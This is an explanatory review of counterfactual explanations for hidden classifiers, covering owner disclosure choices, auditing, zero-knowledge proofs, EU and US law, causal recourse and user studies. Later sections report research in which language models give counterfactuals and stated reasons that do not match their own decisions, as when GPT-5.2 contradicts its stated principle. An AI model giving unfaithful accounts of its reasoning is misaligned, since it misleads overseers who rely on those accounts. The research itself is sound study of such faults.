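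An owner can avoid the conflict by reporting both the income that would have changed this decision and the higher income that would probably still be enough after retraining. An outsider who can't query the classifier can estimate only the second.

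## Explanations supplied by the owner of a hidden classifier

An applicant with no record of past decisions has to rely on what the lender tells her. Suppose she receives a refusal letter with one sentence of explanation: "With an income of 42, you would have been approved." To use it as an account of the refusal, she has to trust that:

- the lender explained the classifier that actually refused her
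- it searched for counterfactuals in the way it describes
- it chose fairly among the valid counterfactuals.

A lender could accidentally explain the wrong classifier, for example if it has retrained the model since the decision. Something similar may have happened in the case behind the CJEU's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (also called *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The assessment company then sent her information, including a score, that showed her credit to be very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. The customer could spot the problem because the explanation contradicted the decision. A wrong explanation that was consistent with the decision could not be detected this way.

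Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan proved in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020) that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote classifier cannot verify that it gives the real reasons for the decision. Suppose a rejected applicant is told that she would have been accepted with an income of 42. Even if she applied again with that income and succeeded, she would not learn what else the search for counterfactuals had found.

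### The owner's choice among true statements

A lender can give a truthful explanation that leaves out what matters most. Suppose its search finds that the applicant would have got the loan with either an income of 42 or an address in postcode A. The lender can report the income and omit the postcode.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that choosing which features to disclose gives owners a new and largely unnoticed kind of power. They group counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give, because both highlight a few features and withhold the rest. Some selection is necessary, since a list of every feature a large model uses would overwhelm the recipient. But the owner decides which features an explanation may include and how to compare changes in different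 features, because neither the law nor the technical proposals settle these questions.

The choice of distance measure alone can determine whether the lender's letter cites income or postcode. Lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual has to describe how to qualify for a loan at a particular rate. The lender might pick the rate it thinks is right for the applicant or the one that earns it the most. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that different changes would get her a cheaper one.

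Even a well-meaning lender has to guess what would help. If an applicant could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job another six months, the better advice depends on how hard it would be to get a raise and how soon she needs the money. The lender could collect more information about her life, but that would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this conflict the autonomy paradox.

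The choice of explanation matters particularly when a decision may be discriminatory. Counterfactual methods favour features that are easy to change, so they can hide that a decision depended largely on something like race and lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control. If the lender's postcode rule works as a proxy for race, a letter about income gives the applicant no reason to complain.

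Barocas and colleagues describe what owners are free to do but offer no evidence of how often owners use this freedom in their own interest. Their argument doesn't depend on bad faith, however. A lender might leave postcodes out of every explanation because few people would move house to get a loan, and an applicant would be just as uninformed as if the lender had meant to hide the role of postcodes.

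### Several counterfactuals instead of one

Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they suggested that a diverse set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. Mothilal and colleagues later built a method that generates such sets. The applicant would learn that her postcode mattered if her letter listed both the income of 42 and the move to postcode A.

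The owner still decides how many counterfactuals to send and what counts as diverse. An income of 42 with a debt of 4, an income of 41 with a debt of 2, and an income of 40 with no debt are three valid counterfactuals, and none involves the postcode.

A stricter rule would leave the owner less choice. It might require the lender to name every feature that could have changed the decision by itself, which for this applicant means income and postcode. To find these features, the lender would run the classifier on the 200 other possible incomes, the 100 other debts and the 25 other postcodes, 325 inputs in total. The rule would still miss cases where the decision changes only if two or more features change together.

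A lender could also let applicants explore its classifier themselves. Barocas and colleagues cite a Credit Karma simulator that lets people try out changes to their credit score. A similar tool for the classifier would give the applicant query access, and she could discover the postcode rule by trying other addresses.

Barocas and colleagues warn that diverse counterfactuals and interactive tools may both reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the classifier. Owners who worry about trade secrets or about people gaming the classifier are therefore unlikely to offer them freely. The worry is realistic because a surrogate trained on the output of such explanations can imitate a classifier closely. Naming the features without giving any values would reveal much less.

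The law could also make false explanations expensive for lenders. Barocas and colleagues recount Wachter and colleagues' argument that a counterfactual should count as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the lender had since changed its classifier. This would give lenders a strong reason to check that their counterfactuals were valid, but no additional reason to mention the postcode.

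### What an honest explanation tells an auditor

Counterfactuals tend to reveal the classifier, which helps an auditor. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much explanations can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In their setting, the owner keeps the classifier hidden but answers each query with a class and an explanation. The auditor knows the type of classifier and has agreed with the owner on an explanation method.

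The auditor wants to know whether the classifier is sensitive to a particular feature, such as a postcode that may be a proxy for race. It is sensitive if two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different classes. Let *s* be the share of such pairs that get different classes. A successful auditor always answers "no" if *s* is zero, and answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if *s* is greater than ε.

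The simplest approach is to test random pairs. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, 299 pairs are enough, by the same calculation as for random samples of closer inputs. The table compares this approach with others that use the type of classifier, the explanations or both.

| Classifier | What the owner returns | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Class only | Order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) |
| Linear, with *d* features | Class only | Order of *d* log(1/ε) |
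| Linear, with *d* features | Class and anchor | Order of *d* log(1/ε) |
| Linear, with *d* features | Class and nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Decision tree with *V* nodes | Class and path through the tree | Order of *V* |

One counterfactual is enough to recover a linear classifier because the shortest line from x to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. The change from x to x′ is therefore proportional to the classifier's weights, and a feature stays the same only if its weight is zero. Within postcode B, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance is an income of 41.2 and a debt of 2.4. Both features change, so the lender uses both. Her debt falls by half as much as her income rises, so the lender subtracts half of debt from income. Because x′ lies on the boundary, the auditor can calculate the threshold as 41.2 − 2.4/2 = 40.

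This test only works if the counterfactual was found using the right distance. The counterfactual in the applicant's letter raises her income to 42 and leaves her debt unchanged, because the lender used a distance that favours changing few features. An auditor who applied the test to this counterfactual would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores debt.

The features must also be able to take any value. The lender's postcode rule has the same effect as adding 90 points for living in postcode A, since this raises even the lowest possible score, −50, to the threshold of 40. Written this way, the whole classifier is linear. If someone could live partly in postcode A, the nearest counterfactual would move the applicant about 4% of the way there and raise her income by 49 pence, which would reveal the postcode rule. Real applicants have only one postcode, so the nearest counterfactual changes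 either her postcode or her finances, depending on the units. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores whatever stayed the same.

An anchor is a rule that describes a region around x where all or nearly all inputs get the same class, such as "postcode B, an income below 40 and a debt above 2". In the worst case, the region extends only away from the boundary, so the anchor doesn't help the auditor locate the boundary. Typical anchors are more useful. In an experiment on census records, they allowed a more accurate estimate of a linear classifier's weights with fewer than half as many queries.

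For a decision tree, the explanation is the path the input takes. If the feature appears on the path, the auditor stops and answers "yes". Otherwise, she changes a value to reach another branch and queries again. Yadav and colleagues ran this audit 1,000 times on each of several trees. The table gives the average number of queries for trees with a maximum depth of 15.

| Data and feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
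|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All of these trees used the feature in question, so the averages measure only how quickly an auditor can find a feature that a tree uses. To rule a feature out, she may have to explore the whole tree. A feature's appearance on a path also doesn't quite prove that the tree's output is sensitive to it, because a tree can split on gender and still assign the same class on both sides.

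All these results assume the owner answers truthfully. If the owner used a substitute classifier to answer every query, no auditor could detect this from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest the owner could instead give the classifier to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

If the classes the owner returns are correct but the explanations may not be, the auditor can query x′ to check that a counterfactual is valid and sample closer inputs to look for a nearer counterfactual. Checking anchors is hardly worth the effort. By the bound in *XAudit*, the auditor needs about 18,400 samples to estimate to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, how often a single anchor holds, but she could answer the original question without explanations by testing 299 random pairs.

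### Proving an explanation without revealing the classifier

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, to reduce how much the recipient has to trust the owner. A commitment is a string that the owner calculates from the classifier's weights and publishes. It doesn't reveal the weights, but the owner cannot later substitute different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement about secret data is true without learning anything else about the data.

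The system covers one explanation method, LIME, which draws random points around x, runs the classifier on them and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. The largest weights indicate which features matter most near x. For a lender, the process would work as follows:

1. The lender publishes commitments to the classifier's weights and to a secret random number. The classifier's architecture is public, and the settings for LIME are either public or covered by a commitment.
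2. The applicant sends her details and a random number of her own.
3. The lender combines the two random numbers to generate LIME's sample points, so neither side can choose them.
4. It runs the classifier on the applicant's details and on the sample points, then calculates the explanation.
5. It generates a proof that the committed weights produced the decision and the results for the sample points, and that the explanation follows from them. For the weighted sum, the proof shows only that the solution is close to the best possible one, which is cheaper than repeating the whole calculation.
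6. The applicant checks the proof against the published commitments.

LIME cannot identify which features affect the decision if the lender refuses everyone similar to the applicant. A variant called BorderLIME therefore searches outward from the applicant in several random directions until the class changes, then applies LIME at the closest point it finds in the other class.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests with five or six trees. The table gives average results for one version of each method with 300 sample points, on a server with 64 processors.

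| Classifier and method | Time to generate the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

The lender does almost all the computation, and the applicant can check the result in under half a second. She then knows that the lender used the same classifier for the decision and the explanation, and ran LIME as described. The lender still chooses the explanation method and its settings, but if it commits to them in advance, it can't adjust them for each applicant.

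The proof doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a correctly calculated LIME explanation can still describe the classifier badly. It also doesn't show how the owner trained the classifier, so a biased classifier could still come with reassuring explanations. *ZKBoost* (2026) addresses part of this gap with a proof that a committed model came from running XGBoost, an algorithm for building sets of decision trees, on a committed dataset. Such a proof would not show that the dataset was fair.

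No published system appears to do the same for counterfactual explanations, although BorderLIME comes close. It applies LIME at a point that is a valid counterfactual, but the applicant receives only the LIME explanation. That point may also not be the nearest counterfactual, because the search tries only a few directions.

A proof for counterfactuals looks feasible for a small classifier like the lender's. To prove validity, it would have to cover two runs of the classifier, the refusal at the applicant's actual income and the approval at 42. To prove minimality, it would also have to cover the 12 closer inputs. Under the stricter rule, the lender must name every feature that could have changed the decision by itself. Even that would need only 326 runs, including the one on the applicant's actual input, which is about as many as LIME's 300 sample points. The proof could reveal that her postcode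 mattered without revealing which postcodes get loans.

Proofs are less practical for larger classifiers. According to *zkComposer* (2026), generating a proof still takes far more computation than running the model, and memory limits the size of the models and inputs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs, and concluded that proofs for the largest models still require research and development.

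### Legal duties when the classifier is a trade secret

Courts and regulators can demand information that an applicant cannot. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the assessment company argued that trade secrets excused it from telling the customer anything more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

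An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the company give the customer the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation herself. The CJEU did not require this. Its ruling covers the procedure actually applied, so a company may not explain a different calculation from the one it used. But if the evidence is secret, the customer may have to rely on the authority or court to check it.

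The judgment, which binds courts throughout the EU, may also limit what an owner can leave out. The letter about income is the kind of statement that the CJEU thought could be enough. But a lender that used the applicant's postcode without mentioning it would probably not meet the requirement to show which of her data it used.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision, here the lender. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness. The right covers decisions that significantly affect people in ways they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender would have to explain clearly what role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it matters most for decisions outside the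 GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, such as those where a loan officer makes the final judgement. Article 86 also allows for exceptions under other EU or national law.

The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act came into force six days before that date and postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay for these uses at 16 months, until December 2027. It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the main obligations for high-risk systems but depends on the classification rules in that chapter.

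US law largely avoids the conflict with trade secrets by requiring less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. In the version of the regulation that Barocas and colleagues quoted in 2019, the lender "must disclose the actual reasons for denial" and may not omit any principal reason. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. In practice, lenders give no more than four reasons.

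The official commentary on the regulation suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average, either among all applicants or among those who only just passed. This comparison can identify a different factor from a counterfactual. Suppose applicants who only just passed at the invented lender have an average income of 45 and an average debt of 8. Another refused applicant in postcode B has an income of 44 and a debt of 36. Her income is 1 point below the average, but her debt takes 18 points off her score, compared with an average of 4. By this comparison, her debt is the principal reason for the refusal. But with deviations of 8 for income and 4 for debt, her nearest counterfactual is an income of 58 with the same debt.

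Neither explanation mentions her postcode. The comparison covers only factors that contribute to the score, and the lender's postcode rule bypasses the score. Whether her postcode was also a principal reason is open to argument, because neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines the term.

Barocas and colleagues propose that the law at least require owners to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one lawyers owe their clients, to choose explanations in the recipient's interest. The disclosure duty would probably be easier to enforce, because a regulator could compare the description with the owner's code. If a lender had to state that its search never changes postcodes, an applicant would at least know to ask about hers.

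## What valid counterfactuals are useful for

A valid counterfactual can help applicants, auditors and engineers. The applicant with the refusal letter wants the next decision to go her way. She needs a counterfactual that will still be valid for her circumstances after she has acted, but it doesn't have to be faithful. An auditor wants to know how the classifier will treat other people and, in addition to validity, needs the counterfactual to be close to the decision boundary. An engineer who wants to find and fix the classifier's faults can use a valid counterfactual that changes more than necessary, as long as it reveals something the classifier does on many inputs.

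### Editing a form and changing a life

An auditor can change one field of a form and leave the others alone, but people can rarely change one of their circumstances without affecting others. A higher salary may lead to more savings, and a job in another town may require a car loan. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual describes the circumstances a person needs to reach but not how to reach them, so advice taken directly from it can involve more change than necessary or fail altogether.

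In their example, a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times his bank balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. He could reach the threshold with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. Both counterfactuals are valid, and each changes its feature only as much as the classifier requires. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the total directly and another $1.50 through the balance. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, and the $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual is two and a half times as large as he needs.

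The savings also change which advice is best. If they are ignored, he needs a 33% higher salary or a 20% higher balance, so the smallest percentage change is to save more. Once the search allows for the savings, a 13% raise is enough, and the raise becomes the smaller change.

Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of an action with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others and on background factors. For the raise to $85,000, the calculation goes as follows:

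1. It works out the applicant's background factors from his current data. His balance is 30% of his salary, or $22,500, plus $2,500 from other sources.
2. It replaces the equation for the feature he acts on, which sets his salary to $85,000.
3. It recalculates everything that depends on this feature. His balance becomes $25,500 plus $2,500, or $28,000.
4. It runs the classifier on the result. The total is exactly $225,000, so he gets the loan.

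The search then looks for the cheapest set of actions A instead of the nearest input:

$$\min_{A}\ \mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_A)\neq f(x),$$

where $x_A$ describes the person after those actions have had all their effects.

Side effects can also work against the person. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who follow a counterfactual that recommends a rice paddy at a higher altitude. Every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which may cancel the benefit. The refused applicant could have the same problem. Her counterfactual income is 42, but the income she needs depends on how her debt changes as her income rises.

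| Change in debt for each extra thousand of income | Income she needs |
|---|---|
| Falls by 500 | 41.2 |
| No change | 42 |
| Rises by 500 | 43.3 |
| Rises by 1,000 | 46 |
| Rises by 2,000 | No income is enough |

The statement "with an income of 42 and a debt of 4, you would have been approved" is true in every row, but it works as advice to earn 42 only in the first two.

Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the features named in a counterfactual leads to exactly that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others. Otherwise the person ends up with different features from those in the counterfactual, and the decision could go either way. For example, one query can show what the classifier would decide about someone with a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000, but further queries can't show whether a raise to $85,000 would produce that balance, because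 that depends on the person's saving habits, which are not part of the classifier.

The main objection to causal recourse is that few people know these equations. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are fully known and that no hidden factor influences several features at once. If the applicant saves only 10% of his raise, a salary of $85,000 brings his total to $215,000 and the lender refuses him again. The counterfactual salary of $100,000 would still get him approved. Ignoring the savings set a higher salary target, which also gave him a margin for error. The causal advice is better only if the causal model describes him correctly.

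Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, ask for less. Their system, LEWIS, needs a record of the classifier's inputs and outputs and a diagram of which features affect which, but not the equations. In exchange, it gives probabilities instead of definite answers. It scores a change from x′ to x by its sufficiency, which here means the chance that people with the value x′ who were refused would have been approved with the value x:

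$$\Pr(\text{approved if } X=x \mid X=x',\ \text{refused},\ k),$$

where k stands for the other circumstances that LEWIS takes into account. For one refused applicant in a German credit dataset, changing the purpose of the loan to furniture would have led to approval with a probability of 28%. For recourse, LEWIS looks for the smallest set of changes with a high enough sufficiency, among features that people can act on. This could help someone who has only past decisions, but the record can't confirm that the diagram is correct.

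Distance is also a poor guide to effort. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 crowd-workers chose the counterfactuals they would prefer. Their choices matched those a distance measure favoured in only 63.81% of cases. After a further study, Choudhury and colleagues developed a model of how people weigh up such changes, which predicted preferences with 84.37% accuracy. The pilot was small, but its result fits the causal argument, since an applicant wants the change that takes the least effort, which may not be the smallest change to the form.

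### Whether counterfactuals help people predict a classifier

People who understand a classifier should be able to anticipate its decisions. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two tests of this. In forward simulation, people see a case and predict the classifier's output. In counterfactual simulation, they have to change a feature so that the output changes.

Researchers have proposed far more methods for producing counterfactuals than they have tested on people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which only 21% included any user testing and about 7% tested a specific property of the proposed method.

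Their own experiment used forward simulation. They showed 127 people the output of an invented app that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. The app used the drinker's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and stomach fullness. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also saw a counterfactual, such as how many units would have put the drinker under the limit. Another group saw a causal explanation, which named the number of units as the reason, and a control group saw only the outcome. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

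| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant but amounted to only about two more correct answers in every 40. Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so guessing would have scored 50%. The counterfactual group did not predict significantly better than the group given causal explanations, although it was much more satisfied and trusting. Warren and colleagues worry that people may come to trust a system without understanding it any better. They cite an earlier study in which rule-based explanations made people feel they understood a system but didn't improve their predictions, and people tended to follow the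 system's advice even when it was wrong.

Whatever explanation they had seen, participants also predicted better when they considered gender or stomach fullness, which have two possible values, than when they considered numbers such as weight. This suggests that the refused applicant might learn more easily from a counterfactual about her postcode than from one about her income, although nobody has tested that.

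*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested whether plausibility helps people learn. Participants played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens leaves from five plants, and a decision tree determined how much the pack grew or shrank. One plant made the pack grow, but only in combination with certain amounts of two others. After every second round, players saw which feeding choices would have produced a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw plausible ones taken from the model's training data.

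Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to work better. They recruited 100 people and, after removing inattentive players, analysed 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group ended with larger packs. The differences were 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations in the last two of the 12 rounds, which are large effects. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each round's pack size depends on the previous one, so the two results partly reflect the same earlier choices. Over the whole game, the average difference between the groups was not significant.

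The result still supports minimality for this purpose. A player who sees the smallest change that would have helped can attribute the improvement to the few leaves that differ. A realistic example from the data may differ in several plants at once, including ones that don't matter. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that larger differences take more memory and attention to process. But the aliens were unfamiliar to everyone, so players had no sense of what a realistic diet would be. Loan applicants know what realistic finances look like, so they might benefit more from plausible counterfactuals.

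A counterfactual can help people get what they want from a model before they can say how the model works. The group that made better choices was no better at naming the plants that mattered. The closest group got 2.85 out of five right on average and the plausible group got 3.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers would have scored 2.5. The groups also rated the explanations about equally.

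### When a language model writes its own counterfactual

A language model can act as a classifier and then write a counterfactual for its own decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, with between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. The researchers ran each model on every input, so they knew its exact decision boundary and could find the nearest valid counterfactual x* for any case. They then asked the model for a counterfactual x′ and measured its excess distance:

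$$d(x,x')-d(x,x^*).$$

The distance is the average change across all features, with each change divided by that feature's range, so opposite corners of the input space are a distance of 1 apart. To check validity, the researchers ran the model on x′ in a new conversation that didn't include the model's earlier answer.

| What the researchers asked for | Valid counterfactuals, income task | Exactly minimal, all tasks |
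|---|---|---|
| Any counterfactual | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| The smallest change that flips the decision | 36.3% | 14.9% |

These figures are averages over the seven models. When asked for any counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 gave valid ones every time, but their average excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were valid, though the valid ones were almost minimal.

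A valid but distant counterfactual reveals little about the boundary because almost any boundary is consistent with it. Suppose the refused applicant knows that the lender has a single income threshold for people with her debt and postcode. Since it refused her at 38, the threshold could be any of the 162 whole numbers from 39 to 200. "With an income of 200 you would have been approved" rules out none of them. "With an income of 42 you would have been approved" rules out all but four. If 42 is also the lowest income that would have been approved, the threshold must be 42. All three statements are true of this lender, and one query could confirm either of the first two, but only the third, that 42 is the minimum, locates the boundary. The largest house in the dataset is as uninformative as the income of 200, since any model that predicts higher prices for bigger houses would price it above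 $1.5 million.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures and ruled out random variation. For one model on the income task, 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Some models had trouble comparing distances, but the reasoning models compared them with at least 98% accuracy and still failed. The researchers also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces. None contained an explicit attempt to predict the model's own decision about the changed house, and the traces described the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

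Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models' predictions often disagree with their own counterfactual reasoning. Newer models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models of different sizes to edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that the model's own classification would change. With each doubling of model size, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points.

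Kalyvas and colleagues call this share "faithfulness", but it measures validity. They also measured how much of the original text remained, which doesn't show how much of the change was unnecessary. Larger models may flip reviews more often because they are better at finding the words that express the sentiment. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, compared with one billion for Kalyvas and colleagues.

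Instructions can make counterfactual explanations more convincing but less often true, as one result from Kalyvas and colleagues shows. When they told a model to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but fewer of the edits changed the model's decision.

Anyone who can query a language model has little reason to rely on the counterfactuals it writes to explain its own answers. For the house-price task, they could search by running the model on houses with similar features until its answer changed. A counterfactual written by the model is a reasonable starting point for that search, but confirming it takes at least one query, and showing that it is minimal takes many more.

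### Testing explanations by what they predict

Language models do better when they explain their decisions in ordinary sentences. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answer questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a related question that differed in at most two features. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

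$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

where Acc is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, and the NSG is 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped predict its other answers. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the gain in accuracy from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. This is consistent with the earlier finding about decision boundaries because the tasks differ. "Your age was the main reason" can help someone predict a model's other answers without giving the age at which the answer changes. As with order-faithfulness, an explanation can score well by getting the important influences right, without exact figures.

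In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders in a single counterfactual query, it chose to swerve, contradicting the principle it had stated.

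It is less clear how much these explanations reveal about the particular model that wrote them. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
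| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than other models' in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But this advantage accounts for only about 5% to 12% of the total gain. Most of the gain came from information that another capable model could have supplied from the question and answer alone. Explanations can therefore pass a prediction test mostly by describing how models in general reason about diabetes or income. Similarly, with FAX, a language model without access to the classifier predicted its outputs well from general knowledge.

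*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that explanations help both people and language models predict a model's behavior. The human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, using 50 original questions with seven variations of each. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the predictor and on how the researchers varied the questions. Explanations written after the answer raised a weaker language model's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points and a stronger one's by 15.6. On one type of question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, below chance, probably because it could decline to guess. Some of its improvement may therefore come from attempting more answers.

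Behaviour that arises in ordinary conversations is harder to predict. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour, edits the prompt and reruns the model to see which edits make the behaviour disappear. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

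Karvonen and colleagues then had another language model predict which edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with three tools for reading the original model's internal activations than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually described both the feature that CHIVE had edited and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, the output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Even full access to a model's internals doesn't help predict its behaviour if nobody can work out from them what the behaviour depends on. Making an edit and rerunning the model shows this directly.

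Predicting how a model will respond to an edited prompt has limited value when, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, someone with access to the model could just run the prompt. Predictions matter most when people can't run the model, or when they have too many cases to run and need to know which to try. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour, and the predictions also improved on new kinds of prompts. Training models to explain their behaviour in open-ended terms gave mixed results.

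Measured faithfulness can also be a poor guide to usefulness. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave language models worked examples with explanations to improve their answers to new questions. Choosing the explanations with the highest faithfulness scores brought only small average gains over choosing at random, and two measures of faithfulness often gave different explanations the highest scores.

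### Finding and repairing a fault

An engineer can use counterfactuals to find out that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. DiDAE, the method that Bender and colleagues designed to change one visual concept at a time, can also rank concepts by how much a classifier depends on them. They tried this on a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary photographs. The concepts came from a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in the internal representation of CLIP, a widely used vision model. The ranking works as follows:

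1. DiDAE fits a surrogate that predicts the classifier's scores from the directions. The fitting method penalises every direction it uses, so only a few remain as candidates.
2. For each photograph and each candidate, it moves the photograph's value for that direction to the highest or lowest value found in real images, whichever should push the decision towards the other class. It continues only if this flips the surrogate.
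3. A generator turns the changed representation into a picture.
4. DiDAE runs the real classifier on the picture. It counts a verified flip only if the class changes and a new measurement confirms that the intended direction moved the right way.
5. It ranks the directions by their verified flips.

The fourth step makes a large difference. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, a direction unhelpfully labelled "hertfordshire" flipped the surrogate for 309 photographs, the second-highest number, but only four of those flips passed verification. The direction for a jet of water flipped the surrogate 444 times, and 92 flips passed. The researchers had filtered the training photographs to make the water jet a shortcut. It came first in the final ranking, which shows that the method can find a known fault.

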